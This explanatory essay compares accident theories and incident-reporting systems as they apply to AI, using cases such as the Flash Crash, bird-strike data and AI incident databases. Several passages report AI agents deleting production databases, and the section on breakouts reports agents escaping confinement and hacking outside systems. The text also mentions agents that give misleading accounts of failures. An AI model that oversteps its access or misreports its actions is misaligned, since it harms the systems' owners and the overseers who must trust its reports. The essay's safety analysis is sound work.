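Delay is useful only if the person watching understands what they see, and at DataTalks.Club Grigorev did not.

Maas shares Perrow's distrust of added safeguards and argues that people may also take more risks because they trust the safeguards. His example of misplaced trust is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War. Its operators were supposed to check the system's requests but approved mistaken ones out of habit.

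The remaining reasons concern people's aims. Developers close to a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and companies may hide incidents from rivals for fear of revealing how their models work. Competitors also gain an advantage by reacting fastest. Maas thought the danger was greatest in war, where two sides' systems could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened.

He made exceptions for AI whose output goes through a slow human organisation, such as a court, where staff have time to notice errors, and for AI in fields like healthcare or transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. These exceptions cover a lot of current AI, so the argument is much stronger for some uses than for AI in general.

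Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's framework. AI is widely available, since far more people can download a model than build a reactor, and it is incomplete, because developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both are good reasons to expect more accidents, because availability mainly raises the number of uses, *n*, and incompleteness raises the chance of failure per use, *p*. But they would increase simple failures as well as normal accidents, so they don't help to show which kind is more common.

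### The Flash Crash

The best-known case of programs interacting badly comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no economic news could explain these swings.

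The official findings, which are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came from the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. Prices were already unsteady, and there were fewer buyers than usual. A mutual fund company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index.
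2. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another.
4. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
5. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and then began to recover.
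6. Many automated traders had meanwhile withdrawn from the market in individual shares, and some shares changed hands at absurd prices.

An invented example shows the fault in the fourth step. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no additional buyers want to keep them.

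Trading firms resumed trading after checking that their data and systems were sound. By about 3 p.m. the worst-hit securities had returned to their earlier prices, according to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The official account fits Perrow's theory well. No program had to malfunction, the programs interacted in a way their owners had not planned, and prices collapsed within minutes. The five-second pause added a little slack, as Perrow recommended. But the account also fits Leveson's theory, because the selling program used feedback about volume but not price, and it fits the simpler explanation that somebody wrote a bad selling rule.

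Researchers still disagree about the cause of the flash crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found that high-frequency traders did not cause it but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Aldrich and colleagues supported the official report and blamed market conditions together with a large, badly executed sell order. They thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the US government accused of placing fake orders, could have caused the crash. If his orders contributed, the crash was partly the result of misuse. Almost six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) listed several rival explanations and suggested that the answer might be a combination of them.

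The selling program followed a fixed rule that a person had written. The crash therefore shows that simple automation can produce this kind of accident, but it is weak evidence about whether learned systems are more prone to it.

### The case for simpler explanations

Many AI failures can be explained without Perrow's theory. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that component failures are more common than normal accidents. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the fragility of machine learning, which can make a tool fail unpredictably and cripple the system around it. On this view, the tool is the main problem, and making it more reliable would prevent most of the harm.

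The agent cases do not look like normal accidents either. Several things went wrong in each, but a reviewer who had listed what the agent could delete would probably have seen the danger. Giving an agent control over both the live data and the backups is the kind of large, avoidable mistake that led Perrow to exclude Bhopal from normal accidents.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that even the famous disasters were not freak accidents, because people usually knew about the hazards and did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. The argument may reflect hindsight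 bias, and a count of similar warnings that came to nothing would make it more convincing.

Software is also easier to repair than a reactor. Airbus could return most of its recalled aircraft to an earlier software version within days. But a rollback mainly limits how often a failure recurs, and it does not restore a deleted database or undo a crash. An update may also fail to fix the problem. The school-bus violations continued after Waymo had updated every car.

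The strongest objection is that people choose how tightly to couple an AI system. A nuclear plant's operators have to manage its steam, but developers do not have to give a coding agent the password to a live database. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen for cars controlled through a language model, so that a misheard request does not trigger the brakes directly. Maas also thinks AI is easier to reconfigure than a power plant. An AIhub article argues that when an agent deletes a production environment, calling this "autonomous behavior" obscures the role of the people who set its permissions, trained it and released it.

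This objection weakens the claim that such accidents are inevitable, but it does not show that they will be rare. Every confirmation takes time, so a company whose rivals let their agents work unattended has a reason to do the same. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few systems connected one model to another. That description is out of date, because agents now pass work to each other and act through tools.

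### People and AI as one reliable organisation

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, took his advice from Perrow's opponents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. He lists five habits of such organisations, and the cases from roads, air traffic control and software give some idea of how far current users of automation have them:

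| Habit | What it requires | Evidence from deployments |
|---|---|---|
| **Preoccupation with failure** | Study every failure and near miss | Partly met. Waymo reports its crashes, but outsiders discovered many of the school-bus violations. |
| **Reluctance to simplify** | Get several different interpretations of an event | Hard to meet with AI alone, because different models often make the same mistakes. |
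| **Sensitivity to operations** | Have people who always know what the system is doing | Waymo has remote staff. At PocketOS nobody could have followed events in time. |
| **Commitment to resilience** | Practise dealing with surprises | DataTalks.Club began testing its backups every night only after it had lost its database. |
| **Flexible structure** | Let anyone who sees a problem stop the work | Users can usually stop an agent, but they have to notice the problem first. |

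Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so the table is probably too harsh on the industry as a whole.

Large internet companies do better at keeping their services running. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, in which a company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If a service uses up this "error budget", new features have to wait. Managers can overrule the engineers but must go through a formal review afterwards. Some companies also break parts of their own systems on purpose to practise recovery. The method works partly because downtime costs the company money. It would do less to protect strangers from harm by an AI system, unless the company counted that harm against the budget too.

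Dietterich also argues that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. His example is face recognition. In 15 trials at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alerts were wrong. He thinks careful staff could cope with this by checking each alert, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not. Similarly, a small company that gives an agent full access to its only database may have nobody free to check what the agent does.

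Dietterich's last proposal is that AI should watch the human team for complacency and overconfidence, with the power to halt operations. This is harder to accept because it adds another part that can fail, and people would soon learn to ignore a monitor with a false-alarm rate like the one in South Wales. His paper is a short argument and does not test the proposal.

### Leveson's approach applied to AI

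Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, the field Leveson helped to build. The chapter treats safety as something that software, people and institutions produce together, so examining the model alone cannot establish it. Kroll and colleagues make the same argument with more cases. They object to treating good scores on measures such as AUC, a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another, as proof of safety.

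A clear AI example is a model that American health providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of past care as a measure of how ill somebody was. Black patients in the United States have less spent on them than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had said they were concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. The model could have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs, because the error was in how the organisation used the prediction.

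They make a similar point about MCAS. Boeing told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. But MCAS worked differently in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about the differences.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, found the same gap in AI testing. Most tests examine the model and may miss problems that arise once people and institutions use it. These works explain why testing parts separately is inadequate, but they are weaker evidence that Leveson's method would do better, because they mostly explain failures people already knew about.

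### A control loop for an AI agent

Suppose a company has an agent that clears unused files from its cloud storage. In Leveson's terms, the loop has these parts:

- **Controller:** the agent, which decides what to delete.
- **Process:** the company's stored files.
- **Feedback:** the file names and dates that the agent's tools return.
- **Process model:** the agent's current picture of which files are in use.
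- **Second controller:** an employee who sets the task and reads the agent's summaries.

A company's accounts department opens one folder only at the end of each tax year. After 11 months without activity, an AI agent classes the folder as unused and deletes it. The storage service correctly carries out the command, and an employee reads that the agent has removed 400 unused files. The company loses its accounts even though every part of the system could pass its own tests.

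An analyst would check the delete command against Leveson's four kinds of unsafe action. The agent might fail to delete something it should, such as expired customer data. It might delete a file that people need, delete one before the backup has finished, or continue after the employee has told it to stop. A good rule for the accounts folder would be that the storage service keeps every deleted file for 13 months, in a place the agent cannot reach. This works even when the agent misunderstands the situation, and it loosens the coupling.

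The method is harder to apply to an AI agent than to the Mars Polar Lander, where engineers could find the place in the program that recorded a touchdown. An agent's representation of its task depends on a trained network and all the text it has processed so far, so an analyst can't simply look it up. The best available substitute is to test the agent in many different situations.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

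In Leveson's typical accident, every part works as specified. This idea is hard to apply to a learned model, which has no complete specification. Its developers choose the training data and the objective, and its behaviour results from training. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model failed or worked as designed, because no document describes what it should have done in that situation.

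Kroll and colleagues don't think this makes AI a special case, because traditional software and hardware also surprise their makers. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode, which lets current through in one direction, into a capacitor, which stores charge. The control computers then got different readings from the same sensors.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an even closer precedent from the 1970s and 1980s. Some industrial controllers adjusted themselves using estimates of how the plant would respond. During long quiet periods, the data varied too little to keep these estimates accurate, and they drifted until the controller suddenly made the plant swing back and forth. The swings provided more varied data, which improved the estimates, and the plant settled down. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it happened only with a real plant.

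These examples show that unspecified behaviour is older than modern AI, but the difference in degree may still matter. Engineers could eventually explain bursting with a few equations. A large language model can respond to almost any text, and nobody has a comparable explanation of what it will do.

The older theories also did not account for a component that looks for a way around a barrier or gives a plausible but false account of what it did. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI that gives a misleading explanation of a failure is harder to repair than one that reports only that something has gone wrong.

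### Observations that would favour one theory

Because the theories overlap, several of them can explain almost any single accident. Comparisons between many systems would be more useful, since the theories predict different patterns:

- **Component faults.** If unreliable models are the main problem, accidents should fall as models improve, even when permissions stay the same. Wang and colleagues' simulations count against this for current models, because the situation affected the rate of harm far more than the choice of model did.
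- **Normal accidents.** Accidents should be more common where many agents share live data, even in careful organisations. Investigators should also keep finding combinations of small faults that no reviewer had listed. The four deletion cases do not fit this pattern.
- **High reliability.** Companies that use the same model with the same permissions should have different accident rates, depending on how well they train staff and study near misses.
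- **Failures of control.** Analysts who draw control loops before release should find hazards that component tests miss and that later appear in use.
- **Epistemic accidents.** The same failure should recur among different users until somebody finds the false belief behind it, and then stop once developers correct it.

The prediction about control loops is probably the easiest to test. A company could give one team a new agent's component tests and another team its control loops, ask each to list the hazards, and compare both lists with what goes wrong over the following year.

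## What incident databases show and leave out

Checking predicted hazards against what later goes wrong requires a record of failures. Records of AI failures are recent and patchy. Aviation's records are much older, and those on bird strikes are detailed enough to show what a count of failures can and can't establish.

### The wildlife strike database

The FAA has collected reports of bird strikes since 1965, though nobody analysed them rigorously until the 1990s. Its National Wildlife Strike Database now also covers bats, land mammals and reptiles. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* reports about 344,000 strikes on civil aircraft in the United States between 1990 and 2025. About 24,500 of them happened in 2025, at 870 airports.

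Most reporting of wildlife strikes on aircraft is voluntary, although air traffic controllers have had to report every strike they learn of since 2012. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), airport staff filed 63% of the reports in 2024, including reports of carcasses they found. Pilots filed 18% and controllers 10%. A full report includes the species, the number of animals, the time, the height, the phase of flight and any damage. People can also send in feathers and other remains, and a Smithsonian laboratory made 7,290 identifications from such remains in 2024.

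The FAA calculates strike rates for airliners at 338 airports certified for passenger service:

| | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported strikes per 100,000 movements** | 12.70 | 41.29 |
| **Damaging strikes per 100,000 movements** | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| **Share of strikes that caused damage** | 11.0% | 3.5% |

A movement is a take-off or a landing, so a flight usually has two. At the 2024 rates, an airliner had a reported strike about once in 1,200 flights and a damaging strike about once in 34,000.

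### Why reports rose and damage did not

Reports per movement more than tripled, while damaging strikes per movement barely changed. The FAA attributes this to people reporting many more of the small birds that rarely do damage. The average reported bird weighed 0.76 kg in 2000 and 0.27 kg in 2024. Reporting also became easier. The FAA says almost nobody filed electronically in 2001, but more than 99% of reports arrived that way by 2023. It also offers a phone app.

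Some of the rise is probably real. Denver International Airport had 863 wildlife strikes in 2025, nearly 30% above its five-year average, according to KUNC's *DIA air traffic is hitting more wildlife than usual* (2026). The US Department of Agriculture, which manages wildlife there, attributes the past decade's increase to more flights, building work that pushes animals towards the airport, and greater awareness of reporting. Dividing strikes by the number of flights adjusts only for the first of these causes.

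Better reporting also makes the share of strikes that cause damage a poor measure of danger. The FAA's *No Fowl Play* cites a fall in this share from 6% in 1996 to 3.7% in 2024 as evidence that its prevention work succeeded. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the annual report, which gives a peak of 18% in 1995. More importantly, the share would fall even without better prevention if airport staff reported more harmless strikes. At the 338 airports, the share fell by about two-thirds, while the chance of damage per movement stayed almost the same.

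A better argument that prevention has worked is that damaging strikes on airliners below 1,500 feet have not become more frequent per takeoff or landing, even though the combined population of 36 large bird species has grown by an estimated 62%. This suggests that airports have become better at keeping large birds away. The evidence is indirect because every certified airport now has a wildlife plan, so there is no comparison group.

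Damaging bird strikes on airliners above 1,500 feet have also become more frequent, and airport staff can do little about birds at that height. The geese that disabled Flight 1549 were at 2,818 feet. At 115 smaller airports that mainly serve private aircraft, the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77% between 2000 and 2024.

### Checking how much is missing

Researchers can estimate how complete a database is by comparing it with a separate list. *Trends wildlife strike reporting*, an earlier study for the FAA, did this with an engine manufacturer's records. If a manufacturer knew of 1,000 strikes and 800 of them were in the FAA's database, the database would contain an estimated 80% of all strikes. The estimate is too high if serious strikes tend to reach both lists, as seems likely.

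Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) puts the share of wildlife strikes reported at 47% for 2009–2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. With the same number of strikes, that increase would produce about 12% more reports. The FAA's annual report cites much higher rates for airliners at certified airports in the same period, 91% of all strikes and 93% of damaging ones. Part of the gap may come from private aircraft, whose pilots report a smaller share of strikes.

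Cost data are even less complete. Only a quarter of damage reports include a repair cost. The FAA projected losses of $473 million for 2024 by assuming that strikes without cost data were as expensive on average as those with it, and says this may be too high. A separate analysis, which the FAA also cites, estimated losses of at least $54.3 million a year for 1990–2018. A few expensive strikes can dominate such averages. In April 2024, for example, one osprey destroyed an engine on an Airbus A321, and the repair cost $8 million.

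Even so, a record this large can measure things that no test could. Between 1990 and 2024, birds damaged at least one engine in 5,522 reported strikes, and more than one in 182 of them. About 6% of the damaged engines were therefore damaged in the same strike as another engine. This share is roughly the β in the formula for backups, although a damaged engine may keep running.

The database also contains 214 bird strikes on angle-of-attack sensors, about six a year. Most presumably did little harm, but even before the crash of Flight 302, designers of software that depends on such a sensor could have learned from these records that birds sometimes hit them.

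### Confidential reports of near misses

A bird strike usually leaves a carcass or a dent, and rarely embarrasses anyone. Many near misses are known only to the person who made the mistake. A pilot who misheard an instruction and almost hit another aircraft has a good reason to keep quiet, especially if the agency asking for reports can also punish pilots.

American aviation collects safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard among voluntary systems outside a regulator's control. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people in the industry trust it more than they would the FAA. It can guarantee reporters anonymity, and the scheme gives them some protection from liability.

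Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, railways and dams. They distinguish reporting meant to prevent future accidents from reporting meant to hold someone responsible for past ones. Few systems do both well, because the threat of a fine discourages the frank reports needed for prevention. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. Regulators can also have a motive not to ask for reports if a long list of incidents would make them look bad.

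These arguments concern trust, which makes people willing to report, but they are not evidence that anyone fixes the reported problems. The two Southwest bird strikes of 2023 are clearer evidence that near misses can lead to changes, since they prompted the NTSB's recommendations and Boeing's planned software update. But smoke in a cockpit is hard to overlook, and those responses came from an investigation, not from ASRS.

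### Databases of AI incidents

The best-known collections of AI failures are independent of industry and government. The AI Incident Database is meant to index harms and near harms from AI. Members of the public submit cases, and the people who run it filter them before publication. In September 2026 the highest incident ID on its front page was 1697, which may not equal the number of incidents.

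The five newest entries at that time give some idea of the mixture:

- A police officer in California used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners.
- A police lieutenant in Kansas used the same company's system to monitor his estranged wife.
- A man in Florida allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour with AI tools.
- An attacker in Zürich reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three small children.
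- An AI program that writes notes during medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record.

Only the last of these five entries is an accident. The other four are misuse, and in the two police cases it is debatable how much, if at all, AI contributed to the harm. Five entries are too few to estimate what share of the whole database is accidents or misuse, but they show why its total is not a count of accidents.

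Incidents can enter the database years after they happen. The news report about the Kansas lieutenant is from October 2022 and the Zürich attack happened in October 2024, but both entered the database in September 2026. A graph of entries by month would partly show when volunteers had time to add old cases.

The OECD's monitor also depends on news reports, and its definitions include harm from deliberate misuse. The three records differ most in where their reports come from and whether anyone can compare them with the amount of use:

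| Record | Source of reports | What it includes | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wildlife strike database** | Airport staff, pilots and controllers | Known collisions, harmful or not | Aircraft movements |
| **AI Incident Database** | Public submissions, often of news articles | Harms and near harms, including misuse | None |
| **OECD monitor** | News reports | Incidents and hazards, including misuse | None |

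Wei and Heim call independent AI databases a good first step but say they often lack the details that engineers need to learn from a failure. The databases also lack support from industry and government. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, while the American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and the engineers who look after the dams.

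### Why news reports can't give a failure rate

The number of reports in a database depends on three things:

**reports = *n* × *p* × *r***

As before, *n* is the number of uses and *p* is the chance of failure per use. The new term, *r*, is the share of failures that reach the database. An invented example for AI agents shows how the three can move in different directions:

| | First year | Second year |
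|---|---|---|
| **Tasks (*n*)** | 100 million | 1 billion |
| **Chance of failure (*p*)** | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| **Failures** | 100 | 500 |
| **Share reported (*r*)** | 20% | 10% |
| **Reports** | 20 | 50 |

Reports rise two and a half times, although each task is half as likely to fail. Total failures rise fivefold, so the report count also understates the growth in harm. A reader who saw only the last row could not work out that the failure rate had fallen or that total failures had risen fivefold.

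The FAA knows how many flights there are, and researchers have estimated what share of bird strikes get reported. AI companies know how much their products are used but rarely publish it, and nobody knows what share of accidents involving those products get reported. That share probably changes a lot over time, because the press may stop covering a kind of accident once it is no longer new.

News coverage also differs between kinds of harm. When police arrest somebody for misusing a system, they often announce it, and a trial produces more reports. A false line in a medical record becomes public only if the patient reads it, recognises the mistake and complains. News-based databases may therefore overstate how common misuse is relative to accidents. Comparing two such databases, as researchers did with the engine manufacturer's records, would not solve this, because both would miss the failures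 that never became news.

A database can still show that a kind of failure is possible. A hospital considering a note-taking program can learn from one entry that these programs sometimes invent drug use in a patient's notes, and have doctors check the notes. But it can't learn from the database whether this happens in one appointment in 100 or one in 100,000.

### What the law requires companies to report

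By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had made incident reporting compulsory specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025 and also creates a channel for reports from the public. New York and Illinois will follow. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the main duties:

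| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315** (from the start of 2027) | Developers of frontier AI | 72 hours |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

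The laws' definitions of an incident matter more than their reporting deadlines. The three American state laws cover "critical safety incidents" and define them in essentially the same narrow way. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. This excludes most near misses. It might also exclude an agent's deletion of a small company's database, unless the loss counted as serious harm to property.

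Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. It had not taken effect when Wei and Heim wrote.

NHTSA's separate order for driverless cars covers crashes, so it doesn't capture near misses such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. It also doesn't supply mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the company publishes its own figures.

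### The dispute over breakouts

In the second half of 2026, the debate about disclosure focused on breakouts, in which AI agents leave the environment their developers confined them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

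Fischer and Presta report that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report one. American computer-crime law is also a poor fit because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without permission, and that person is hard to identify when an agent acts by itself.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It's unclear whether European rules required OpenAI to report the attack, since it caused none of the harms in their definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

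A government whose system has been breached needs to know about it long before anyone can explain why it happened. Companies have a reasonable argument for waiting, because early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI wanted to finish its internal investigation before it contacted Australia, but it later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Aviation investigators already share early findings. The NTSB released its factual account of the JetBlue upset while the cause was still uncertain.

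OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face and let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic published a detailed report on its own agents' breakouts. Both reports give other developers more information than a short legal notice would. But this kind of disclosure is voluntary, and outsiders can't count the cases a company never mentions. In September 2026 six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but an audit may find a problem without the people it affected ever hearing about it.

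### Whether AI needs its own reporting system and investigators

In *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (2025), Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University and Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI want AI to borrow directly from aviation. They propose a recorder for AI systems, mandatory reporting of high-risk incidents, and a confidential, non-punitive system for reporting other incidents. They also suggest legal protection and tax incentives for companies that take part.

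There is a strong case for fitting agents with recorders. Wang and colleagues had too little detail to tell why their simulations of the DataTalks.Club and Amazon deletions caused no harm. A log of the conversation, tool outputs, model version and the agent's permissions would let investigators rerun the same situation. The log would not settle what the agent "knew". It would also have to survive the accident. Both flight recorders on Jeju Air Flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the crash.

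Such a log could also help with near misses, which Maas thought people might not recognise in AI. If an agent asks to delete a live database and a person refuses, the refusal prevents the harm and marks the event as worth studying. Companies could divide the number of these refusals by the number of tasks to get the kind of rate that can't be calculated from news reports.

The comparison with aviation is limited because airlines, airports and controllers form a fairly small community with common procedures, while almost anyone can use AI for almost anything. Wei and Heim think agricultural pesticides are a closer parallel in this respect. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres each see part of the harm, so several reporting systems have to share data. AI may need something similar, starting with a form for ordinary users to report harm to the developer, which some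 developers do not have.

Murdick and Vogel warn of reporting fatigue, in which people stop filing useful reports because they have to file too many. The wildlife database received more than 22,000 reports in 2024, most involving no damage, which suggests that many minor reports are manageable if each is short and somebody checks them. But a report on an agent that got around a restriction would take far longer to write and read.

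Secrecy is a harder problem. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about a safety hazard helps others avoid it, but sharing a security weakness can help attackers. A report on a breakout may do both, because other laboratories can learn from it how an agent escaped and intruders can learn how to get in. Confidential reports reduce this danger, but they would not satisfy Australia, which needed to know that an agent had breached an Australian system. Confidential reporting could therefore add to the duty to notify victims but not replace it.

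The NTSB, a possible model for an AI investigation body, has no regulatory power and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because the companies get access to what the investigators learn. But the NTSB can only recommend changes. In 1976 it recommended testing engines with more birds, and the FAA did not issue the rule behind the current tests until 2000. AI developers release new models several times a year, so after a delay of even a few months, the recommended repairs could be for a system that nobody uses any more.
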